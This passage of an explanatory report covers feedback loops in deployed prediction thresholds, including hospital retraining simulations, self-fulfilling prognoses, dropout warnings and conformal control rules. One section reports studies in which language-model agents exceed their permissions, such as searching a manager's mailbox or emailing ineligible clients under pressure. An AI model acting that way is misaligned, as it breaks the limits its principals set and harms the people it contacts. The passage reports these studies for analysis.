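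The harm to the model is surprisingly large given how few patients were saved, and another assumption may explain part of it. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that doctors sometimes neglect patients whom the model calls safe, so they changed the outcome from survival to death for 1% of the patients it had correctly called safe. They describe the comparison model as having no effect on patients, so presumably it caused no neglect.

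If a threshold has to catch a fixed share of deaths, a few deaths among patients who looked healthy can move it a long way. As a rough calculation, suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die, and the model flags 90 of them and gives the all-clear to 400 of the survivors. If the hospital saves 5% of those 90, the model still catches 89.5% of recorded deaths, so the threshold hardly needs to move. But if neglect also adds four deaths among patients with low scores, the share caught drops to 86%. To get back to 90%, the hospital must lower its threshold far enough to catch about four of the 14 deaths it now misses, and it will then also flag every survivor who scores as high as they did. This calculation ignores the way retraining changes the scores themselves. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining impairs a model even when there is little or no neglect, but their main figures include neglect.

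The losses levelled off after two or three rounds of retraining, so this loop made the model worse but did not keep degrading it. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid warns that a naively deployed model can "eventually render itself useless", a stronger claim than the simulation supports. In the version of the study published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023, specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining, according to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). These are relative losses, so the fall from 0.44 to 0.27 counts as 39%.

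The threshold was also unreliable over time. A value that caught 90% of deaths in the existing records could catch a very different share of later deaths.

#### One model's success and another model's data

In a second scenario, the hospital first used a model that predicts acute kidney injury, and later trained another to predict death. The training records contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of which came within 72 hours of a kidney injury. When doctors prevented 5% of the kidney injuries that the first model had correctly predicted, 18 of these deaths disappeared from the records. When they prevented 50%, 185 did. The new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58 at 5% and to 0.54 at 50%. One model's effect on patient records can therefore make another model less accurate before it is ever used, and the second model's own history would not show its developers the cause.

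When both models ran at once, even new predictions became outdated, because acting on one model's prediction changed the condition that the other had assessed. When doctors acted on 75% of correct warnings, the share of predictions that were both valid and correct fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death. This happens without retraining, so it is a separate problem from threshold drift.

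### Retraining after false alarms

Vaid and colleagues mostly altered the outcomes of patients whom the model had judged correctly. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, studied wrong predictions that cause the outcome they predict. In their example, a model wrongly predicts that an intensive-care patient will die, doctors switch to palliative care, and the patient dies. The prediction then looks correct in the hospital's records, and retraining on them makes the model more confident that similar patients will die.

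This study was also a simulation, based on about 31,000 records from a Boston intensive-care unit. The model predicted whether a patient would die within 48 hours. Adam and colleagues trained it on the first three years of records, then updated it every year, reset its threshold and tested it on the following year's patients. In most of the experiments, they recorded every false alarm as a death. This is a deliberate worst case, equivalent to a hospital where the model makes every decision alone, so the results show how the loop behaves but not how much harm it does in real wards.

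Rare outcomes make the problem worse. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients would die even with treatment, and the model wrongly predicts death for 1% of the other 9,900. If those 99 patients lose treatment and die, about half of the 199 deaths in the next training set will be people who could have lived, even though the false alarm rate was only 1%.

#### The choice of threshold

The threshold determines how many such errors enter the data. Developers often choose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which balances the share of deaths caught against the share of alarms that are correct. In the intensive-care records, that threshold produced false alarms for 19% of survivors. The corresponding figure was 36% in the German loan records that Elkan discussed.

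Adam and colleagues compared two ways of resetting the threshold at each update. One maximised the F1 score, and the other held the false alarm rate at about 9%, which gave a lower F1 score at the start. After the first few years, the model with the stricter threshold was on average better at ranking patients by risk. With the larger of the two neural networks they tried, it also ended with the higher F1 score, even though its threshold was not chosen to maximise F1. An operator who picks the best threshold for current data can therefore end up with a worse model than an operator who allows for the next few rounds of retraining.

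Doctors who override the model can help more than a stricter threshold does. Adam and colleagues compared two models. One had a 20% false alarm rate, but half of its false alarms had no effect. The other had a 10% rate, and all of its false alarms came true. Both initially added about the same number of errors to the data, but the model with the 20% rate deteriorated less. A stricter threshold removes only borderline errors, while random corrections also remove some of the errors the model is most confident about.

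#### What slowed the deterioration

Simpler models lost less accuracy from feedback. When the false alarm rate was 20%, a logistic regression lost much less accuracy than a network with four hidden layers, because the larger network could fit the false death labels more closely. Without feedback, the larger network eventually performed better, so a developer who tests only on clean data would choose the model that deteriorates faster under feedback.

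Frequent updates did more damage than rare ones when each update used only a recent window of records, because the original, uncorrupted records soon dropped out. They did no more damage than rare ones when each update used all past records. The imaginary bridge app also did worse when it discarded its history.

Leaving every flagged patient out of the retraining data was the crudest correction tried on the intensive-care records, and the most effective. Vaid and colleagues similarly dropped the patients whose predictions doctors had acted on, but this did not restore the lost specificity. The results probably differ because the simulations make different assumptions. Adam and colleagues' simulation alters only flagged patients' outcomes, whereas in Vaid and colleagues' simulation, deaths from neglect occur among patients the model did not flag, so those deaths stay in the data.

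Neither simulation followed a real model through retraining in a working hospital. Adam and colleagues cite Nikhil Malik's 2020 analysis of house prices as evidence from a deployed system. Malik found that automatic valuations on the property website Zillow amplified pricing errors, particularly by pushing prices up after overestimates. He used past market data rather than an experiment.

### Harmful models that look accurate

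*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that checking a model's accuracy after deployment can fail to reveal that its predictions are self-fulfilling. In the paper's example, a hospital decides to reserve palliative radiotherapy, which has side effects, for the patients with advanced cancer whom a model predicts will live longest. The model uses tumour growth rate, and patients with fast-growing tumours have the worse prognosis. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit from it.

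The table adds invented numbers to this example and assumes the two groups are the same size. Accuracy here means the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen survivor has a better score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Six-month survival, slow tumours | Six-month survival, fast tumours | Overall survival | AUC of the model |
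|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (before the model) | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Only patients with a good prognosis | 70% | 25% | 47.5% | 0.73 |
| Only patients with fast tumours | 68% | 50% | 59% | 0.59 |

The harmful policy raises the AUC because it widens the gap between the groups. The policy in the last row keeps almost all of the benefit with half the treatment, but it lowers the AUC slightly. If the hospital retrained its model after adopting the harmful policy, the new model would be both accurate and performatively stable, because it would correctly predict 25% survival for fast tumours and that prediction would support the decision not to treat them.

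AUC can also make a helpful model look useless. If doctors treat high-risk patients and the treatment works, their outcomes become more like everyone else's. In the blood results example, suppose that 10% of the hospital's other patients die. Once the alerts have cut the high-risk group's death rate to 10% too, the model's AUC is 0.5. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would withdraw it even though its alerts were preventing deaths.

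Calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, doesn't distinguish harmful changes from beneficial ones either. In the table, the original model predicted 50% survival for fast tumours, but only 25% of those patients survived under the harmful policy. A calibration check would show this mismatch, but it would also show one after a beneficial change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then either it changed no treatment decisions or the changes made no difference to outcomes. A model that stays perfectly calibrated was therefore not useful for choosing treatments.

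The theorems cover a simple setting in which patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, the previous policy treated either everyone or nobody, and the hospital deploys the model once without retraining it. The numerical experiments used made-up populations, not patient data. In them, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. The experiments don't show how often this happens in real hospitals. Within their setting, the theorems do prove that a model can stay accurate after deployment and still be harmful, contrary to a common assumption.

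### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Schools offer field data on what happens around a deployed threshold. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives dropout warnings as an example of a prediction that the institution intends to affect the outcome, because a good warning does not come true. Wisconsin's education department ran a dropout warning system from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

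*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system using records of about 215,000 students. The score was each student's estimated probability of graduating on time, so a lower score meant higher risk. The department compared the score with a fixed cut-off of 0.785, allowing a margin of about 0.03 either way. It labelled students below roughly 0.755 "high risk", those above roughly 0.815 "low risk" and those in between "moderate risk". About 11% of students were labelled high risk and 6% moderate risk. The department advised schools to attend to the high-risk students first.

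#### What happened at the cut-off

Students who score just above and just below a cut-off are almost alike, apart from the label. If the label leads schools to give effective help, the graduation rate should jump at the cut-off. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues looked for this jump among students within 0.01 of each cut-off in districts that used the system.

| Change of label | Estimated effect on on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval | Students |
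|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

Both estimates are in the hoped-for direction, but both intervals include zero, so the study does not establish the jump in Wisconsin's graduation rates that Farina and Perdomo cited as a reason to expect discontinuous distribution maps. Their theorem holds without it, and the general point that a threshold can cause a jump also stands. If the true effect is 4.8 points, a study would need around four times as many students near the boundary to have a good chance of detecting it.

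Even a real jump of that size would produce very weak feedback across the state. Moving the high-risk boundary by 0.01 would change the labels of about 950 students. If the label raised their graduation rate by 4.8 points, about 45 more of them would graduate, or 0.02% of the students in the study. The graduation rate's sensitivity to the boundary would therefore be only about 0.02.

#### A slow loop with a fixed threshold

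The department kept its cut-off fixed but trained new models every year, so any feedback would have come through retraining. It would also have been slow, because the department had to wait years to learn whether students graduated. The department trained its 2020–21 model for 13- and 14-year-olds on data from students who had been in the same grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. The first available scores date from 2013–14, so students whose schools had seen scores could not enter the training data until 2018–19, about five years before the system ended.

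The scores were badly calibrated and consistently too pessimistic. Among white students with a true graduation rate of 80%, for example, the model predicted about 35%. A self-defeating loop would produce an error in this direction, since students would do better than predicted after receiving help. But the gap is 45 points, and the confidence interval for the warnings' effect at the cut-off extends to less than 12 points. Unless the warnings helped students far below the cut-off much more than those near it, most of the error must have another cause.

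About two-thirds of districts regularly looked at the scores, but researchers can't trace the loop any further because schools had no set instructions for acting on a score and no one systematically recorded what help students received. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues also cite a randomised trial of early-warning systems in 73 Midwestern schools, which found slightly less chronic absence after a year but no change in the other outcomes measured, such as suspensions and low grades.

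They suspect that prediction was never the main obstacle. When a model used only data about schools and districts, 68% of the students it ranked in the riskiest 11% graduated on time. In the group picked out by a model with data on individual students, 61% did. Both groups had plenty of room for improvement, so the quality of the help probably mattered more than the choice of score. If schools have little effective help to give, there is barely any feedback loop, because a warning can be neither self-defeating nor self-fulfilling.

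### Language-model agents that tune themselves

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, often with tools such as search or email. Some agents rewrite their own prompts, store past cases in memory or adjust their rules for accepting and rejecting requests. Such an agent could recalibrate itself without an operator deciding that it should.

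A customer-service agent that remembers every refund it has approved could raise its own limit over time. If it accepts any request up to 10% above the largest refund in its memory, and that refund was $100, the first customer can get $110. If each later customer also requests the maximum, the second gets $121 and the twentieth gets $673. Each refund is only 10% above the last, but approving it raises the next limit by 10%, so the loop has a gain of 1.1.

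#### Tuning on a rare condition

This example is invented, but researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital have observed a related instability in a working system. MGH CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with Pythia, a program in which agents repeatedly revise a prompt for detecting symptoms in clinical data. The researchers tested it on shortness of breath (present in 23% of cases), chest pain (12%) and brain fog after Covid (3%).

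Sensitivity, the share of true cases detected, swung between 100% and zero from one revision to the next, and the swings were worst for the rarest symptom. For brain fog, the system at one point had an accuracy of 95% while detecting no cases. About 30 in 1,000 cases would have brain fog, so a program that always answered "no" would be more accurate, at 97%. The system's lower accuracy means that it also raised about 20 false alarms in those 1,000 cases.

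Rarity probably contributes in two ways. A rare symptom has little effect on overall accuracy, so a prompt can score well even if it misses the symptom. It also leaves few true cases to learn from. A set of 200 cases would contain about six with brain fog, so a revision that changed the answer for three of them would move the sensitivity by 50 percentage points.

The researchers then added a second agent to monitor and correct the process, but this made the swings larger. When the prompt became too cautious about flagging patients, the second agent pushed it so far the other way that it flagged too many healthy ones, and the next correction overshot again. A gain below −1 has the same effect in a simple loop. The researchers had success with an agent that left the revisions alone and picked the best prompt at the end. With this agent, the system outperformed word lists compiled by experts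 by 331% on brain fog and 7% on chest pain.

MGH CLAI presents this as a general failure of self-improving AI, but three symptoms and one program are limited evidence for so broad a claim. The loop also differs from those in the hospital simulations. Pythia changed its prompt, but its answers did not change which patients had brain fog, so the instability came from the method of revision and not from self-induced drift. The remedy of picking the best prompt works if the researchers know the right answers independently. If an agent had to judge its prompts by records that its own decisions had produced, it might select the one that missed brain fog most consistently, because those records would list the missed cases as healthy patients.

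#### Straying within a single task

Research on agents also uses "drift" for something that involves no recalibration. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that exceed their permissions while doing an ordinary job. An agent asked to draft a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for useful background, although the task doesn't require it. The paper tests 13 language models on 648 purpose-built tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut. Models that completed at least 90% of the tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. For 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so the shortcuts were rarely necessary. Because every task contains a temptation, these rates are weak evidence of how often agents overstep in normal use.

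Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, tested how an agent responds to pressure from a manager. The agent worked for a simulated Hong Kong investment firm and had to email clients who met three conditions, including consent to marketing. In the runs with the most pressure, the manager sent six messages complaining that the agent was reaching too few people. Under that pressure, the agent contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when its instructions listed the conditions, and in 13 of 15 when they didn't. In one run it wrote to 220 people, although only 14 were eligible.

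Neither study updated anything between runs. An agent may seem to shift its threshold within a run, as when it widens its mailing list as messages accumulate, but the next run starts with the same model and instructions. Overstepping in one run therefore does not make an agent more likely to overstep in the next. Cao and colleagues found that each model's rate was almost the same when they repeated the tests. Clearer instructions or tighter permissions can address this kind of failure, whereas a feedback loop would keep changing the agent's behaviour after a task ended.

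None of these three agent studies measures whether data from an agent's own decisions shifts its acceptance threshold. A direct test would give two copies of an agent the same stream of requests for several weeks. One copy would keep its memory and revised rules, and the other would reset to its original state every morning. If the first gradually began accepting requests that the second still refused, its own past decisions would be the most likely cause, since everything else would be the same.

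## Controlling how the threshold is updated

An operator can choose how a threshold is updated from new data, even though it has little control over how people react to the threshold. Control engineers face a similar choice when they design a thermostat. With the same room and boiler, a badly tuned thermostat makes the temperature swing between too hot and too cold, while a well-tuned one lets it settle. Whether a threshold settles after repeated recalibration also depends partly on the rule that turns each new estimate into the next threshold.

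### Moving only part of the way

The simplest such rule is damping. Suppose the threshold is a distance d from its equilibrium, and ordinary recalibration with a gain of k would put it at kd. A damped update covers only a fraction h of the gap between the two:

d + h × (kd − d) = (1 − h(1 − k)) × d.

The gain therefore changes from k to 1 − h(1 − k).

| Original gain k | Fraction h | Damped gain | Size of an error of 1 after 20 rounds |
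|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 1 (no damping) | −1.5 | 3,325 |
| −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | almost zero |
| 0.5 | 1 (no damping) | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.003 |
| 1.1 | 1 (no damping) | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 2.7 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.2 |

When k is −1.5, full moves make the loop swing more and more widely, but halving each move makes it converge quickly. Any positive h below 2/(1 − k), which is 0.8 here, makes the loop stable. The bridge app whose drivers responded gradually had a gain of −5 near its stable forecast, so it needs an h below 1/3. If it moves a sixth of the way each night, a forecast that starts at 0 goes to 0.17, 0.31 and 0.42, then reaches the stable value of 0.5 on the fourth night.

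Damping cannot stabilise the loop when k is 1.1, because the damped gain is 1 + 0.1h, which is above 1 for every positive h. An error grows tenfold in 25 rounds without damping and in 232 rounds with h at 0.1. Each recalibration moves the threshold away from the equilibrium, and damping only shortens the step. An operator who knew that k was above 1 could move the threshold in the opposite direction, but the same rule would destabilise any loop with k below 1. A penalty on large predictions, as in Hardt's video platform, can stabilise a loop like this because it changes the new estimate itself, while damping changes only how far the operator moves towards that estimate.

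*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) derives a similar limit for neural networks that keep learning while they control a machine. Learning converges if the step size is below 2/L, where L is the greatest curvature of the loss. In the threshold loop, 1 − k takes the place of L.

Damping also doesn't change the equilibrium. If flawed data shift every new estimate by b, the threshold still settles b / (1 − k) from its correct value, whatever h is. The fraud detector that learned only from the transactions it had passed would still end up flagging everything, but with h at 0.1 it would take about ten times as long.

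When k is between 0 and 1, the loop settles without damping, and damping slows it down. If external drift moves the equilibrium by 0.01 every round and k is 0.5, the undamped threshold trails the equilibrium by 0.02. With h at 0.25, it trails by 0.08. But damping also averages out noise. In a loop with no feedback, an h of 0.1 reduces the threshold's random fluctuations to less than a quarter of those in the individual estimates. An operator therefore needs a rough estimate of k before choosing h, because the right amount of damping for a loop that swings back and forth would make a slow loop follow changes poorly.

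### Limits and dead bands

Many operators would rather set a simple bound, such as a hard limit on the threshold, than estimate a gain. For the lender whose equilibrium was 0.167, with a starting error of 0.01 and a gain of 1.1, a threshold capped at 0.25 reaches the cap in round 23 and stays there. The cap prevents the extreme outcome, in which the lender refuses nobody, but it doesn't correct the error. The final threshold depends on the chosen cap, and because the threshold stops moving, a report that tracked only its movement would show a stable system.

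Another option is to limit how far the threshold can move in one round. With a gain of 1.1, this turns exponential growth into steady growth in the same direction. With a gain of −1.5, it helps more because it stops the swings from widening, but it doesn't end them. If the limit is 0.01, the threshold eventually jumps back and forth across its equilibrium by 0.01 every round.

Lippi used a limit of this kind in a simulation of an exoskeleton joint, capping the size of each learning step because the curvature L is too hard to calculate while a machine is running. Without the cap, the network overreacted to brief disturbances and made the joint chatter. The simulation supports the principle but gives little guidance on what limit a lender should use, because borrowers take months to respond and a joint takes only moments.

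A dead band leaves the threshold alone unless the new estimate differs from it by more than some amount w. It prevents needless changes when the differences are mostly noise. The proposed move in the simple loop is (k − 1) × d, so the threshold stays put whenever its error is at most

w / |1 − k|.

If w is 0.005, loops with gains of 1.1 and 0.9 both do not respond to errors of up to 0.05. This stops a small initial error from growing in the first loop, but it also leaves errors in the second that would have been corrected without the band. In both cases, the remaining error can be ten times the width of the band. Above 0.05, both loops behave as they would without the band, so the error keeps growing in the loop with a gain of 1.1.

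The fraud detector's threshold moved a long way at first and then in smaller and smaller steps. With normally distributed scores and a dead band of 0.05, the threshold would stop moving in round 11, with the detector flagging 10.5% of transactions instead of the intended 1%. This is much better than flagging everything, but the dead band would stop the drift only because the steps had become small.

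### Steering by the error rate

Damping, limits and dead bands all start from a new estimate of where the threshold should be. An operator can also ignore that estimate and adjust the threshold according to its mistakes. Let error(t) be 1 if the decision in round t was a mistake and 0 if it wasn't. The rule is

q(t+1) = q(t) + h × (error(t) − target),

where q is the threshold, a higher q makes mistakes less likely, and h is now a step size. With a target of 10% and an h of 0.05, each mistake raises the threshold by 0.045 and each correct decision lowers it by 0.005. One mistake in ten therefore leaves it where it started. Engineers call this integral action, because the threshold accumulates all past deviations from the target. Atarmla's monitor, which aimed for a fixed alarm rate, worked in the same way.

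The rule comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that give a range of answers instead of a single one. A forecaster might predict tomorrow's electricity demand as 5,000 megawatts plus or minus q. The score is the distance between the forecast and the actual demand, and the forecaster makes an error if the score exceeds q. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced a version that adjusts which percentile of past scores the forecaster uses as q. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) showed that adjusting q directly also works, and that the earlier method is a special case.

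#### Why the guarantee survives feedback

The proof is short. Adding up the updates over T rounds gives

average error rate − target = (q(T+1) − q(1)) / (h × T).

If every score lies between −b and b, the threshold can't go far outside that range. Above b, no score exceeds it, so there are no errors and it falls. Below −b, every case is an error and it rises. The numerator therefore stays bounded while the denominator grows. For a threshold that starts at 0, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the average error rate is within

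(b + h) / (h × T)

of the target. If b is 1 and h is 0.05, this is 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.21 points after 10,000.

The guarantee holds however the scores are generated, even if they follow a trend, jump, or respond to every threshold the operator has used before. Retraining, by contrast, converges only if the population's reaction is weak enough. The rule is a form of online gradient descent, as are some of the no-regret methods behind Farina and Perdomo's stable mixtures.

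However, the guarantee covers only the average. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the usual conformal guarantee for this reason. An operator that makes no errors for nine months and is wrong about everything in the tenth has met a 10% target. The threshold can also keep swinging if people react sharply to it, even while the errors average out. If several thresholds produce the same error rate, the guarantee doesn't determine which one the operator ends up with.

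The step size h controls how quickly the rule responds. Gibbs and Candès consider a simplified case without noise, in which the error rate moves by c for each unit that the adjusted quantity moves. Each round then multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ch, which has the same form as the damped gain. A larger h makes the rule follow changes faster but makes the ranges more erratic. Gibbs and Candès find that the best h grows with the square root of how far the ideal setting moves each round.

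Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on forecasts of stock market volatility, aiming for ranges that contained the true value 90% of the time. Over two-year windows, the adaptive rule's success rate stayed as close to 90% as random variation would allow. A fixed setting fell well short for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They showed results for four of the 12 stocks they examined, chosen because the fixed setting clearly failed on them, but the adaptive rule did well on all 12. These tests involve external drift, so the evidence that the rule also copes with self-induced drift comes from the proof.

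### The lender that never lends again

The proof requires feedback on every error, but a lender doesn't find out whether applicants it refused would have defaulted. Suppose high scores again mean safe borrowers, all scores lie between 0 and 1, and the lender wants at most 5% of its loans to default. It sets h to 0.1 and updates the threshold only when a loan ends. A default raises the threshold by 0.095, and a repayment lowers it by 0.005.

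If the threshold is 0.85 and the next two loans default, it rises to 1.04. No applicant can score that high, so the lender makes no more loans, observes no more outcomes and never moves the threshold again. As long as a default is always possible, a lender that follows this rule for long enough will almost certainly reach this point. A smaller h delays this but doesn't prevent it. The average default rate at that point could be anything, because the guarantee applies only if the number of observed loans keeps growing.

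The lender can start lending again if it counts every refusal as a case without a bad loan, because it then knows error(t) for every applicant. Each refusal lowers the threshold by 0.005, so the threshold is back below 1 after nine refusals. The same sum as before shows that bad loans can't exceed 5% of applications in the long run, even if applicants react to the threshold.

But the target is now a share of applications rather than loans. If the lender accepts half of its applicants, 5% of applications is 10% of loans. The lender also still has no information about the people it wrongly refused, because each of those refusals counts as a success. Random audits address both problems by providing outcomes whatever the threshold is, but they have drawbacks.

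Incomplete records cause a milder version of the same problem. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) starts from the same update, in which only the recorded error moves the threshold, and examines the case where those records may be wrong. If a hospital recorded a fifth of its model's mistakes as successes, for example, the rule would hold the recorded error rate at 10%, but the true rate would be 12.5%.

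### Adding a forecast and a stronger correction

Industrial controllers often combine three responses, known together as PID control. The proportional part responds to the latest error, the integral part to the accumulated error, and the derivative part to the direction in which things are heading. Angelopoulos and colleagues built a conformal version:

next threshold = forecast of the next score + response to the latest error + response to the accumulated error.

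A second model makes the forecast from any patterns it finds in past scores. The response to the accumulated error is weak when the total is near its target, rises steeply as the total moves away, and becomes infinite if the total gets too far. This response can therefore keep the long-run error rate on target even when the scores have no upper limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds however bad the forecasts are, as long as they stay within the same range as the scores.

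Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to four-week-ahead forecasts of Covid-19 deaths in California, with ranges meant to contain the true number 80% of the time. During one ten-week stretch of the winter wave of 2020–21, the ranges from the ensemble forecast used in official US communications missed the true number eight times. The controlled version missed it three times, because its second model had learned from similar errors in other states. The researchers expect such large improvements only where the original forecasts are flawed.

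Forecasts need more care in a feedback loop. If raising the threshold causes higher scores, a forecast of higher scores helps cause them by raising the threshold. The error rate can stay on target while the threshold climbs, so it wouldn't reveal the problem.

Later work refines the response to each error. *Relevance-Aware Thresholding in Online Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (Dupuy, Xu and colleagues, 2025) bases the size of the correction on the size of the miss. If the true value is 6.1, a range of 0 to 6 misses narrowly and a range of 0 to 2 misses by a lot, but the standard rule makes the same correction for both. On Amazon's stock price, the change made the ranges narrower with one forecasting model. With another, the typical range was narrower but the average was slightly wider, because of a sharp increase at the end of the series. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for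 time series* (2026) combines several PID controllers with different settings, since no single setting suits both calm and turbulent periods.

### Late and missing answers

Loans take months or years to default, and an integral rule keeps moving while it waits. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, prove that the long-run guarantee survives if there is a maximum delay, but that the threshold can overshoot the top of its range by as much as

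h × (1 − target) × (delay + 1).

If the lender learns each outcome 1,000 cases late, with an h of 0.01 and a target of 5%, the threshold could in the worst case overshoot by 9.5 on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. This happens when the lender learns of a long run of past errors, which keep raising the threshold after it is already high enough to prevent new ones. To keep the possible overshoot below 0.1, the lender would need an h of about 0.0001, and the rule would then take far longer to reach its target.

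Other methods deal with cases where the system never learns the right answer. In *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, Yang, Kim and Park (2026) consider a system that learns the right answer only if its range contained it. Otherwise, the system learns only that it missed. That is enough for the simple rule for q, but not for methods that recalculate the threshold from past scores. Yang, Kim and Park treat each candidate threshold as an option in a bandit problem and use each result to update several candidates at once. For instance, if a narrow range contained the right answer, every wider one would have too. Their long-run guarantee holds even if earlier decisions affect the data. But a lender that refuses an applicant doesn't find out whether it made a mistake, so it has less information than their method requires.

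*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. In its setting, a system either makes a decision and never learns whether it was right, or sends the case to an expert and learns the answer. For example, a cheap safety monitor for a language model can pass difficult inputs to a person. The method sends a random share of cases to the expert, whatever the threshold, so it can't get stuck as the lender did. It gives each answer extra weight to represent the cases without one, as an audit sample does.

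Over T cases, the method sends a share of about 1/T^(1/3) to the expert, which is about 1% for a million cases. The bound on how far the success rate can fall below its target shrinks at the same rate. With a million cases and 100 candidate thresholds, the bound is about 5.3 percentage points, counting each case sent to the expert as a failure. A system with a target of 90% would have a guaranteed average success rate of about 85%. Choosing cases for the expert more cleverly provably can't improve the guarantee in the worst case.

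However, Skalse and colleagues assume that the whole sequence of cases is fixed in advance, which rules out people who react to the threshold. Their method therefore handles missing answers but not self-induced drift. Yang, Kim and Park's method handles the drift but not unknown mistakes, so neither fully covers a lender, who usually has both problems.

Two other papers model the system's influence on its data directly. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reweights the calibration data to account for how the system's choices produced them. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) controls risk by adjusting how likely the system is to take each action. These approaches suit systems that choose actions at random with known probabilities, not a lender that applies a strict threshold.

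### Relaxing from a safe threshold

An integral rule corrects mistakes after they happen. *Performative Risk Control* describes a way to keep the risk within a limit from the start. In its notation, a higher threshold λ is more cautious, and there is a safe value at which no loss can occur. For a lender, the safe value might send every application to a human reviewer. In each round the lender collects data under its current threshold, then moves to the lowest λ for which

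loss of λ on those data + confidence margin + G × (current threshold − λ) ≤ limit.

The confidence margin accounts for the limited sample size. The last term accounts for the population's reaction, and the lender chooses G. The threshold never becomes stricter, and the procedure stops when the next step would be too small to matter.

Suppose the loss limit is 5%, the current loss is 2% and the confidence margin is 1 percentage point, which leaves 2 points. If relaxing the threshold by x would add 0.3x to the loss on existing data, and G is 1, then 1.3x can be at most 0.02, so the lender relaxes the threshold by 0.015. If the population's reaction adds at most another 0.5x, the new loss is at most 3.2%. A lender that ignored the reaction by setting G to 0 would relax the threshold by 0.067, and its loss could reach 7.3%.

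The proof follows the same steps. The new threshold's loss is its loss on the old data plus the change caused by the reaction. The paper assumes this change is at most γ times the distance the threshold moves, where γ measures sensitivity in terms of losses. If G is at least γ, the last term covers this change and the loss stays within the limit. The confidence margins are wide enough for this to hold in every round at once with a chosen probability.

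#### The credit experiment

The researchers tested the procedure on public credit records with simulated applicant reactions. The model predicted each applicant's risk of serious delinquency, and the lender automatically approved anyone below a cut-off and sent the rest to human review. Applicants lowered their predicted risk by 0.3 whenever that was enough to get approved. The loss was the share of all applicants who were approved automatically and then became delinquent.

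The limit on the loss was 0.3, each round used 2,000 applicants, and the guarantee was meant to hold with 90% probability. The researchers found that γ was at most 1.38. When G was at least 1.38, the procedure kept the loss below the limit and stopped close to it. Larger values of G meant smaller steps and more rounds. The final loss also stayed within the limit for some values of G that were too small for the theorem to apply, including 0.5, so the bound was conservative for this population.

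A limit of 0.3 is looser than it sounds, because the researchers balanced the data so that half of the applicants would become delinquent. The lender could automatically approve 60% of that half and still meet the limit. The researchers also ran a version with a more realistic delinquency rate of 6.4%, in which they controlled the average of the worst 10% of losses. That version needed 10,000 applicants per round because so few applicants caused any loss. Its γ was at most 0.205, but G had to be at least 2.05, because a reaction can change the average of the worst 10% of losses by ten times as much as it changes the overall average.

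#### What the lender has to know in advance

The main difficulty is choosing G. In the simulation, the researchers could calculate γ because they had written the rule for how applicants react. They acknowledge that a real lender has to rely on what it knows about its market. The lender could compare the data from its first two thresholds, but that would measure the reaction over only one small step, and the guarantee needs a limit for the whole range. If many applicants reacted at one particular threshold, no finite G would be large enough. If the lender chose a very high G to be safe, the procedure might never leave its starting point.

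The procedure also needs outcomes for people the current threshold would reject, because it has to estimate the loss at a lower threshold. The credit records contained these outcomes. A real lender would have them only for applicants its reviewers approved, so it would need an audit sample for the others.

The theorem also assumes that the data depend only on the current threshold. If a recession began after the procedure had stopped, the loss could exceed the limit, and the procedure would not tighten the threshold again. An integral rule would respond to the recession, but only after some bad loans. A lender could use the cautious procedure to introduce a threshold and an integral rule to maintain it, though neither method's guarantee covers the combination.

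### The same error rate for different people

A controller can hit its target while individuals get very different results depending on how it started. A system is ergodic, in the sense used here, if its long-run averages don't depend on its starting state. *On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles* (Fioravanti, Mareček and colleagues, 2018) proves that integral control can destroy this property even when it keeps the total exactly on target.

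In their example, ten users share a resource that five should be using at any time. A controller broadcasts a signal, such as a price, and adjusts it according to how many users are taking the resource. Five users nearly always take the resource when the signal is above 5, and the other five nearly always take it when the signal is below 1. In both cases the expected total is five, so the average error is zero and the signal has no tendency to change.

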